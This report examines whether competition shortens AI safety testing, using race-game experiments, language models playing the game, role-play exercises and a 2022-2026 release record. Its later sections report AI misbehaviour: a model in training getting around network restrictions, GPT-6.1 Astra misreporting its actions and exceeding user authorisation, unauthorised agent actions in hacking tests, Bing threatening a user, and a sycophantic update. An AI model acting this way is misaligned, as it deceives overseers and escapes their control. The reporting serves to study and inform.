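The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under both maximums. To measure attitudes to risk, the experimenters had asked each participant to pick one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. These choices did not predict how participants played the race.

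After seeing this behaviour, the experimenters added the group with a 10% maximum, who chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison. But the groups played at different times and differed in makeup. In the 10% group, 69% of the players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference is not significant in regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

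Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the game, in which players tend to imitate strategies that earn more. At its main settings, the model predicts that players choose Unsafe 98% of the time when the maximum risk is 60%, and 2% of the time when it is 90%. Real players did not show this drop. The model comes closer to their behaviour when higher earnings have only a weak effect on which strategies spread, and when players often switch strategy at random.

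### How players responded to their rivals

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward. They chose these analyses after the registered predictions had failed, so confirming the results will require a new experiment.

Players' clearest tendency was to copy their rivals. In the fullest regression, when a player's own last move was Safe, a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). If that player would otherwise have been equally likely to choose either option, the chance of Unsafe rose to about 65%. Players were also more likely to choose Safe after a rival had done so.

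The effect may be weaker than this. The registered statistical model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race, gives a coefficient of only 0.282 (p = 0.057), just short of the usual threshold for significance.

The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the coefficient for each step of lead is −0.296 (p = 0.048), so a player who was one step ahead would choose Unsafe about 43% of the time instead of 50%. Without players' first-round choices in the regression, the coefficient is −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

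This is hard to untangle partly because Unsafe moves are what put a player ahead. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found that people who won the race had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than people who lost.

Players who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. The coefficient is 0.291 in the simplest regression, which is significant, and 0.217 in the fullest, which is just short of significance.

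Together, these patterns explain little of what people did. Pham and colleagues trained a classifier to predict each player's next choice from both players' last moves, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number. It scored 54% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

The regressions also can't show that one player's Unsafe move caused the next player's, because each move depends on the whole race up to that point. An experimenter could test this by pairing people with a computer that chooses its moves at random.

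Every participant had a rival, which is a more serious gap for anyone studying whether competition causes haste. Without a group that played alone, or one in which a lottery awarded the prize regardless of speed, researchers cannot tell how many of the Unsafe choices came from competition. Some people might have chosen Unsafe just as often without a rival, for the extra earnings in each round.

### A disaster that spares the loser

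In this game, only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, and it hurts only that player, so it is not a shared hazard.

This difference changes the best way to play. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Unsafe. A player who also always chooses Unsafe will tie and can expect 6.8 units. A player who chooses Safe once and then always Unsafe will finish half a step behind and collect 16.6 units in a nine-round race, with no risk. Losing deliberately therefore protects a player in the game, but a real developer can't protect itself from a shared hazard by coming second.

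In this game, a rival's disaster doesn't harm the other player, so the experiment can't test one of the main arguments from the formal models, that a firm may as well race because a rival's disaster would harm it anyway.

It is hard to guess how people would behave if a setback wiped out both players' earnings. In this experiment, players bore the full loss from their own setbacks and still chose Unsafe more than half the time, so they might be even less careful if someone else bore part of the loss. But some people take more care when their choices could hurt others, and a player who could no longer avoid a setback by losing the race might try harder to keep both sides safe.

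### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself, and compared seven of them with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5.

A language model can answer "Unsafe" without having followed the game, so Pham and colleagues first tested one model's understanding. They collected 685 answers to questions about the rules and about positions in the race:

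| Type of question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recalling the rules | 97% |
| Working out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstructing the current position | 37% |
| Updating the position after a move | 22% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 17% |

In this test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that was not among the seven, knew the rules but often lost track of the race. Showing it verified arithmetic raised its overall accuracy from 52% to 76%. The newer models may have followed the game much better, but they did not take the same test.

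The wording of the game also affected Qwen's choices. In one trial, Pham and colleagues replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and set the game in eight stories. The story influenced the model's choices when P stood for Safe, but not when Q did, although the rules were identical. The model failed a comprehension test for this trial, so its choices are poor evidence of any strategy.

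The average for GPT-5.4-nano was 54%, very close to the human 56%. But the two groups played differently. The table below shows how heavily a classifier relied on each fact about the race to predict a player's next choice:

| | Humans | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move | 48% | 7% |
| Gap between the players | 14% | 33% |
| Maximum risk | 12% | 22% |
| Player's own last move | 6% | 18% |
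| Round number | 20% | 20% |

The rival's last move was by far the most useful clue to what a person would do next, but it was almost useless for predicting GPT-5.4-nano's next move. The classifier predicted both groups only slightly better than guessing, so the exact percentages don't mean much. A policy that worked by making rivals' restraint visible might therefore affect people but not GPT-5.4-nano, even though their averages were similar.

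Claude Opus 5's average of 33% Unsafe is more clearly misleading, because it describes hardly any of the races the model played. The model chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at high risk. This pattern also earns the most for two players who always make the same choice. With a 10% maximum risk, Unsafe earns 61.2 and Safe earns 59, while with a 90% maximum, Safe earns 59 and Unsafe earns 6.8. The model kept to Safe at high risk even though a single Unsafe move would have won the prize. GPT-5-nano hardly responded to risk, choosing Unsafe 12% to 15% of the time at every level.

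People played in more varied ways than any of the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns. The human players used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used two. Replacing people with copies of one model would therefore make a simulated race much less varied than a real one.

A model's instructions could affect its play more than anything in the race. Several models also played with prompts that described their company's executive, with descriptions ranging from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious executive to the most risk-loving one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Human players' appetite for risk, measured by a gamble they chose beforehand, had almost no correlation with their play (r = −0.015). Anyone who simulates an AI race with language models can therefore get a safe or a reckless result by changing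 a sentence in the prompt.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so these races can't settle the theorists' disagreement about what happens when more developers enter.

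### Role-playing the race

In role-play exercises, players can negotiate, make threats and invent their own policies, which they can't do when they only choose between two buttons. One such exercise, Intelligence Rising, is about the development of advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games of it played between 2020 and 2024.

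In the basic version, two teams play countries and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to fund, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can also keep these decisions secret afterwards. A facilitator works out the consequences. Each team has its own victory conditions, but this game does include a shared hazard, because everyone loses in some outcomes.

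Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team in their games ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though most players in at least 25 of the games worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Teams did reach international agreements, but these often came under strain. Companies usually advanced faster than governments could respond, and governments tended to react to problems after they appeared.

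These findings are based on few written records. After each game, facilitators could fill in a form describing the main events, but they did so for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote a report for the client after about a quarter of the games. The rest of the evidence comes from the memories of three facilitators. A fourth researcher, who had not run any games, had each facilitator read their own old forms and list their observations separately, then led a discussion to combine the lists.

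The same three people had helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. In the journal version, Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They also explain that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments took the initiative, which makes it unsurprising that companies raced. The facilitator even had to judge how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be.

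The teams' refusal to delay is harder to dismiss, because they were free to wait. But a game lasts only a few hours, and players who have spent them building towards an advanced AI may want to see what happens when they deploy it. They also don't have to live with the consequences.

### Sharing and withholding safety knowledge

Neither Fernández Domingos and Han nor Pham and colleagues let players choose whether to share a safety technique. A controlled experiment that does so is hard to find, though one may exist. In Intelligence Rising, teams could keep research secret, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss safety research that teams did not share. But the researchers did not compare games where sharing safety research was mandatory to games where it was optional, so their study can't show whether secrecy made disasters more likely.

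In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, a player's setbacks harm no one else, so a player who found a way to reduce setbacks would gain nothing by giving it to a rival. A useful experiment on sharing would need a setback that wiped out both players' earnings. One player would start with a technique that halved the risk of each Unsafe move and would decide whether to share it. Comparing these races with ones in which both players automatically got the technique would show how often people withhold it and how much both players lose as a result.

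The existing experiment offers a hint about one objection to sharing, that people who get a safer technology will use it more recklessly. Players with a 60% maximum risk chose Unsafe 56% of the time, so a typical winner would have faced a setback risk of about 33%. Players with a 10% maximum chose Unsafe 64% of the time, so a typical winner would have faced a risk of about 6.4%, compared with 5.6% if this group had been as careful as the first. Their extra recklessness cancelled only about 3% of the reduction in risk.

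This is much less than in Gan's simulation, where developers' extra speed cancelled about a quarter of the benefit of better safety research. But the two groups in the experiment were not closely matched, and the players themselves suffered all the harm from their recklessness. People might respond more strongly if others suffered most of the harm.

### From players to companies

Participants in the human experiment played for a few pounds in a session of about 20 minutes, against a stranger they would not knowingly meet again. A frontier developer has billions of dollars at stake and will face the same rivals with its next model. The larger stakes could make it more reckless than the participants, but expecting to face those rivals again could make it more cautious.

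Players also saw exactly how safely their rival had just behaved. A company can see when a rival releases a model, but usually not which tests the rival skipped. If companies copy each other, they may be copying a rival's speed, or what they imagine the rival did to achieve it. People copied the Safe moves they could see, which gives some support to proposals to let outside evaluators report on developers' restraint. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency and monitoring for this reason, but they did not test either.

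Participants in the human experiment chose between two buttons marked SAFE and UNSAFE. At a real company, engineers, safety staff, lawyers and executives argue about whether another week of testing would find anything, and regulators or customers may punish a bad decision. In the theoretical race by Cimpeanu and colleagues, developers who ignored safety could be found out and lose their income from that round, but the human experiment had no such penalty.

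The screen also showed players their exact risk of a setback after each round, so they had no reason to disagree about it. But developers have to estimate the danger of a model that nobody has deployed before, and the most optimistic of them may deploy first. An experiment that gave each player a different, imperfect estimate of the risk would be closer to that situation.

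## What the record of model releases shows

Launch dates, system cards, official statements and newspaper reports since late 2022 can help show whether competition made AI companies hurry. This record is incomplete, because companies announce when a model comes out but seldom how long they tested it or which tests they dropped. The most revealing details tend to come from unnamed employees, who may know only part of what happened.

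### What an early release earns

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. Google had shown a similar chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public. By December 2025 ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *ChatGPT în Criză?*.

That head start didn't stop rivals from gaining users. Google's Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million in October, after Google launched an image generator called Nano Banana. A popular release can quickly win users even for a developer that is behind, which gives every developer a reason to keep releasing.

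Investors also watch who is ahead. Mediafax describes OpenAI as unprofitable and forced to raise money almost constantly, while Google can pay for AI out of its other revenue. OpenAI projects that it needs about $200 billion in revenue to become profitable by 2030. A few months in second place could hurt OpenAI more than Google, because investors might hesitate to fund OpenAI's next model.

The evidence on talent is more anecdotal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers two months earlier, so the offers fit the idea that a company has to pay more for researchers once it falls behind. But Altman had an interest in making a rival look desperate, and a Meta executive accused him of exaggerating.

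Releasing a model also gives the company data from conversations, which show which answers people prefer and where the model fails. The company can use both to train the next model. Conversations also reveal safety problems, including some that no tester thought of. OpenAI has long given this as a reason to release models in steps. Because some problems are found only through use, a later launch isn't automatically safer.

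### What a rushed release can cost

Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on February 8, 2023, after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard turned out to contain a factual error. The error, about a telescope, endangered nobody. Investors may have been reacting as much to Microsoft's progress in AI as to the mistake, so the loss is a poor estimate of what carelessness costs a company.

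Lawsuits take longer. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged that the company had rushed GPT-4o, the model he used, to market. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. The parents sued 15 months after GPT-4o's launch, but OpenAI began benefiting from the launch immediately. Executives who discount distant costs will overvalue a launch.

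Business customers can switch suppliers if a model proves unreliable, though figures on this are hard to find because clients that leave rarely explain why in public. Customers can also leave a company that moves too slowly. Anthropic's growing popularity with businesses was one of the pressures on OpenAI in late 2025.

### Bing and Bard in 2023

Microsoft released its new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot built on an early version of GPT-4, to a limited number of users on February 7, 2023. Google had announced Bard the day before. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the launch, "The race starts today." He told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance.

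Within ten days of its release, Bing's chatbot had declared its love for a New York Times columnist and threatened a student who had published its hidden instructions. Microsoft replied that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it needed real users to find such problems. On February 17 it limited people to five questions per conversation and 50 a day.

Microsoft had some warning. In November 2022 a user complained on its support forum about hostile answers from the same chatbot, which the company was testing in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later told the New York Times that Microsoft had run tests there without waiting for approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it.

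Rivalry explains the launch of Bing's chatbot better than it explains most launches, because Microsoft's chief executive described it as a race. OpenAI did not release the same underlying model until March 14, and spent more than six months on safety work after training it. Still, Microsoft may just not have expected people to chat with a search engine for hours. It also gained little from going first, since Bing still had only about 3% of the search market a year later.

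Google also hurried to release its chatbot, Bard. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that members of Google's responsible-innovation team had judged Bard unready because it could cause harm, and that their manager, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai replied that she had reported the risks to senior leaders, who decided to go ahead with a limited experiment. Google had held back LaMDA for more than a year, but it launched Bard within four months of ChatGPT. It now had much more to lose by waiting, even though the risks of chatbots hadn't become much smaller.

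### GPT-4o's week of testing in 2024

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the date, and that staff had received invitations to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that executives had wanted to launch ahead of Google's event and that safety staff had worked 20-hour days. The Journal's sources said a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion.

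OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the company was rethinking its approach.

The week covers only some of the testing. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, outside experts had been trying to make versions of GPT-4o misbehave since early March, about two and a half months before the launch. The persuasion result is also less alarming than it sounds, because the system card OpenAI published in August rated the model's persuasion risk "medium", and the company's rules allowed it to release medium-risk models. More time might have given OpenAI a more accurate rating without changing its decision.

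This case has the clearest account from these years of a deadline shortening a particular set of tests. The link to Google comes from unnamed sources, but the dates are consistent with it. A company with no rivals might also set a launch date and rush to meet it, although it would have less reason to refuse a week's delay.

### From months to days in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its newest models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasts this with the six months allowed for GPT-4 and links the change to competition from Google, Meta and xAI. One current tester called the change "reckless". Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also reports that testing time fell from months to days.

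OpenAI answered that it used automated tools and tested models that were nearly final. If a program can do overnight what once took people a month, then less testing was lost than the drop in days suggests. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Automated tests are better at repeating questions somebody has already thought of than at making this kind of discovery.

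GPT-4 is also an unusual model to compare with. When OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, ChatGPT did not exist and no rival was selling a comparable product. Competition could explain the drop in testing time from six months to days. Some drop would also be likely if GPT-4 was a large, unfamiliar advance and later models were smaller steps that testers could examine with existing methods.

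The time given to outside testers hasn't fallen steadily. The table below draws on miclchen's list, which an AI model compiled from public documents and a person spot-checked. Some entries show how long testers had access, and others show how long they worked.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
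| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

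The time METR had to test OpenAI's models tripled between early 2025 and GPT-5, even though competition was intense throughout. The Financial Times' story can still be true, because a company may give one tester three weeks and another three days. Many developers never disclose how long outside tests last, so these models may not be typical.

### The update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively agreeable. The model praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published an unusually detailed explanation.

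OpenAI had changed several things at once, including adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It launched the update based on the test and trial results despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to let behavioural problems block future launches even when no test score confirmed them.

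Lack of time was only part of the problem. With another month, OpenAI could have followed up on the testers' doubts, but rerunning its existing tests would have produced the same good scores. OpenAI's wish to please users probably mattered more. Competition strengthens that wish, but a company without rivals also wants customers to come back.

OpenAI faced the same temptation again in December, when Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Tangermann describes Altman's demand that OpenAI lead LM Arena, which ranks models by which of two answers people prefer, and plans to make better use of user signals. Tangermann warns that this could make the models more sycophantic.

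After the code red, Tangermann thought it likely that OpenAI was hurrying out its next model, GPT-5.2, in response to Google's Gemini 3. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, said that the extra resources had helped but weren't the reason for the release date, and that work on the model had been going on for many months. Altman's memo postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. This is strong evidence that a rival changed OpenAI's priorities, but it doesn't show that OpenAI dropped any safety tests.

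### Models that came out before their safety reports

Several developers released models in 2025 without the system card that usually accompanies them:

- OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on February 2 and published its system card on February 25.
- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25 and published a short model card about three weeks later. It called the first release experimental and said that it had tested the model beforehand.
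- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and published a model card in late August, after safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had criticised the omission.

A late safety report means that millions of people may be using a model before any outsider can check what the company looked for, though it doesn't prove that the company skipped tests. By the time critics find a gap, the company has already gained most of the benefit of releasing early.

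Low priority seems to explain the delays as well as rivalry does, since none of these companies lost much by publishing late. Rivalry could explain them if writing the report would have held up the launch, but a company can write most of it while tests are running, and Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages with Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4.1 is a different case because OpenAI decided that the model didn't need a report.

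### Short testing windows in 2026

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. They argue that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because there is usually no time to design a new test, build the software that lets a model show its full ability, or repeat a failed experiment.

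Charnock and colleagues also give reasons why a developer might prefer a short testing window even without a rival. The developer's staff have to supervise the testers, and a model may change so much in 20 business days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. The developer could avoid the second problem by finishing the model first and then waiting for the tests, but that kind of delay loses it customers.

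The UK AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on February 5, 2026. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, received a first version on January 24 and a second on January 26. It decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the right experiments would have taken significant time. OpenAI released a competing coding model on the same day as Opus 4.6, so Anthropic was under pressure to launch, but no public evidence shows that it chose the date for that reason.

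Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes the model's safety evaluation as the most comprehensive the company had attempted. In a section on the integrity of evaluations under time pressure, Anthropic acknowledges that it used the model to debug the software that was testing it. A deceptive model could in theory exploit that role, though Anthropic didn't think this one had.

Anthropic was also running out of useful tests. It could easily rule out that a model could replace an entry-level AI researcher if the model scored below certain thresholds, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. The company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could do the whole job. A longer testing period would have helped only if someone had used it to build harder tests.

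By July, some testers were getting only days with a model, down from weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several testers often shared a single, usage-limited connection to the model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he said.

Cost is another explanation for limited testing. The chief executive of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a harder hacking test would require buying knowledge of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. When he raised this with one frontier developer, the developer suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead. A slower race would give testers more time to find other ways of measuring the same ability, though it wouldn't make those flaws cheaper.

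Testers got deeper access to some models. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received a version without the usual safeguards and could read the model's unedited reasoning. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published findings. The public record of release testing therefore depends partly on companies with a stake in the findings.

*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing a Financial Times story, reports that Anthropic gave the UK institute no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. The same underlying model also powers Fable 5.1, which is generally available. Anthropic gave no public explanation. Haste is one possible reason. Security is another, since some weeks earlier the institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during hacking tests, 17 of them involving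 Mythos 5, and Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations to tighten security. A third is that Mythos 5.1 was restricted to selected American organisations, although Mythos 5 had been too, and the institute did test that model. The institute was again among the testers of the next version, released in November.

More testing time at the end of development may not be the best remedy. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo would benefit from this, but it is right about the timing, since the incident happened during a test.

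### Google's four models in seven weeks

Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Outside testing of the four models one after another, at 20 business days each, would have taken 16 weeks. Google must have tested the models in parallel, given them shorter tests, or relied on results from one model when it assessed the next.

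The release dates can't show which of these Google did. A company can start testing a model months before launch and still release one every two weeks. The models also belong to one family, so some test results for one may apply to another. And Google first offered the strongest, Gemini 4 Carbon, only to selected users.

Rivalry is a plausible cause of the pace of releases. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and Anthropic followed with new Claude models. But Google's Neon ranked third and did coding tasks at about half the cost of its strongest competitors, so Google was also adding a model at a price it had not offered, which a company might do without fear of losing a race.

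Outside evaluators can't double their staff every time developers double their releases, so each model gets fewer hours of expert attention, whatever the developers' motives. This can happen even if no company shortens its own testing.

### When companies waited

The US government caused at least one of this year's delays when it limited the June release of GPT-5.6 by approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's compliance shows that a frontier developer can survive a slower launch, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have chosen one voluntarily.

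OpenAI's actions in August are better evidence of a company's own caution. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 OpenAI announced it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming Astra model, and would expand testing and slow development until it had the right safeguards. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "great cost and delays to frontier research". New monitors alone used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used.

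OpenAI's rivals had no obligation to wait, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration. OpenAI slowed down anyway, but a second break-in after the Hugging Face incident could have brought lawsuits or new laws. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, 27 days after the first warning. It is unclear how much later this was than OpenAI had planned.

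### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done.

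*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported its own actions. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it relied on outside tools when this was unsafe.

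The faults were closely connected to an improvement in GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less likely than earlier models to give up when a task became difficult. Jain explained that OpenAI has to balance avoiding this "laziness" against keeping the model within scope. An agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is worth more to customers, but it's also more likely to get around one that someone put there on purpose. OpenAI chose not to accept that risk for the sake of selling a more persistent model.

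This is the best-documented case of a leading developer finishing its tests, disliking the results and giving up a planned launch. It contradicts a strong version of the first claim, that competition always outweighs safety concerns. One exception doesn't refute a weaker version, that competition shortens testing on average. The developer may also have had motives other than concern about a disaster.

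One of these is product quality. A business customer doesn't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to hold back such a model even if it posed no danger to anyone else, so the decision is weaker evidence of how the company would handle hazards that customers never notice.

OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. On September 20, another of its models, still in training, had got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause a run if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes, though this alert may have had a lower priority. OpenAI disclosed the incident on September 25 and paused the training of its most advanced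 models.

The announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra came three days after that. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) notes that it was also one day before AI executives were due at the White House and Altman was due to speak at OpenAI's developer conference. Visible restraint was useful that week, but the good publicity was probably a side benefit, since the Wall Street Journal had broken the story and the test results were reason enough for the decision.

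OpenAI also had other products to sell. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and the company had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. A spokesperson said that more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A company loses less by dropping an update than by dropping its only competitive model. The decision still hurt OpenAI's competitive position, because Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in Artificial Analysis' ranking at the end of October, when GPT-6.1 Astra should have been on the market.

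In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, says the company now requires safety cases and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It says these requirements "slow the pace of model releases", but not by how much. Customers waited about a month longer than planned for an improved Astra. OpenAI still released at least four models between early September and late November, though Google released as many in seven weeks.

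## What companies' own rules and joint pledges say about rivals

Release dates rarely show why a company hurried, but the leading developers have written down how a rival's behaviour could change their own safeguards, and since September their chief executives have argued in public about slowing down together. The executives have products to sell and laws to influence, so their most believable statements are the embarrassing ones, such as an admission that competition could weaken a company's safety rules.

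### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework determines which safeguards a model needs once its dangerous abilities reach a "High" or "Critical" level. The company revised it in April 2025. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it announced that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to do four things:

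- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's

A rival's release can make the third condition easy to meet. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards keep the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack at 1%, and dropping some of them would raise it to 5%. If a rival releases an equally capable model without those safeguards, attackers can use that model, and the chance rises to 5% even if OpenAI keeps its own. OpenAI could then drop the same safeguards and add almost nothing to the risk.

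This reasoning makes some sense for misuse, because attackers need only one unguarded model. It applies less well to models that cause harm without anyone asking them to, because each additional badly controlled model adds its own chance of disaster.

The fourth condition stops companies from undercutting each other indefinitely. If every developer had this clause and obeyed it, none would fall below the least careful company's level, but one careless company could still pull all the others down towards its level.

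OpenAI's executives would decide whether the company had met the conditions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, they can approve or reject safety recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and notes that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. About 16 months later, OpenAI had to work out a response for GPT-6 Astra, and the company slowed down.

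Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some protections achieve little unless everyone has them. For example, expensive security around Google's model weights protects the public less if a thief can steal an equally capable model from another company.

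Both clauses show that the companies expected competition to put pressure on their safeguards, but not that either company has given in to it. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause, so that should be easy to find, but a company can also shorten a test without invoking any clause.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The original 2023 policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, implied that the company would "temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Anthropic removed this promise on February 24, 2026.

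In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had moved slowly on safety, and one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. Its models passed most of the quick tests on biological weapons, which didn't prove that they were dangerous but meant Anthropic couldn't make a strong case that they were safe. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish.

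The trial is an example of deployment outpacing testing even when a company pays for the tests. Slower development would have given the researchers time to finish while the models they were testing were still the newest.

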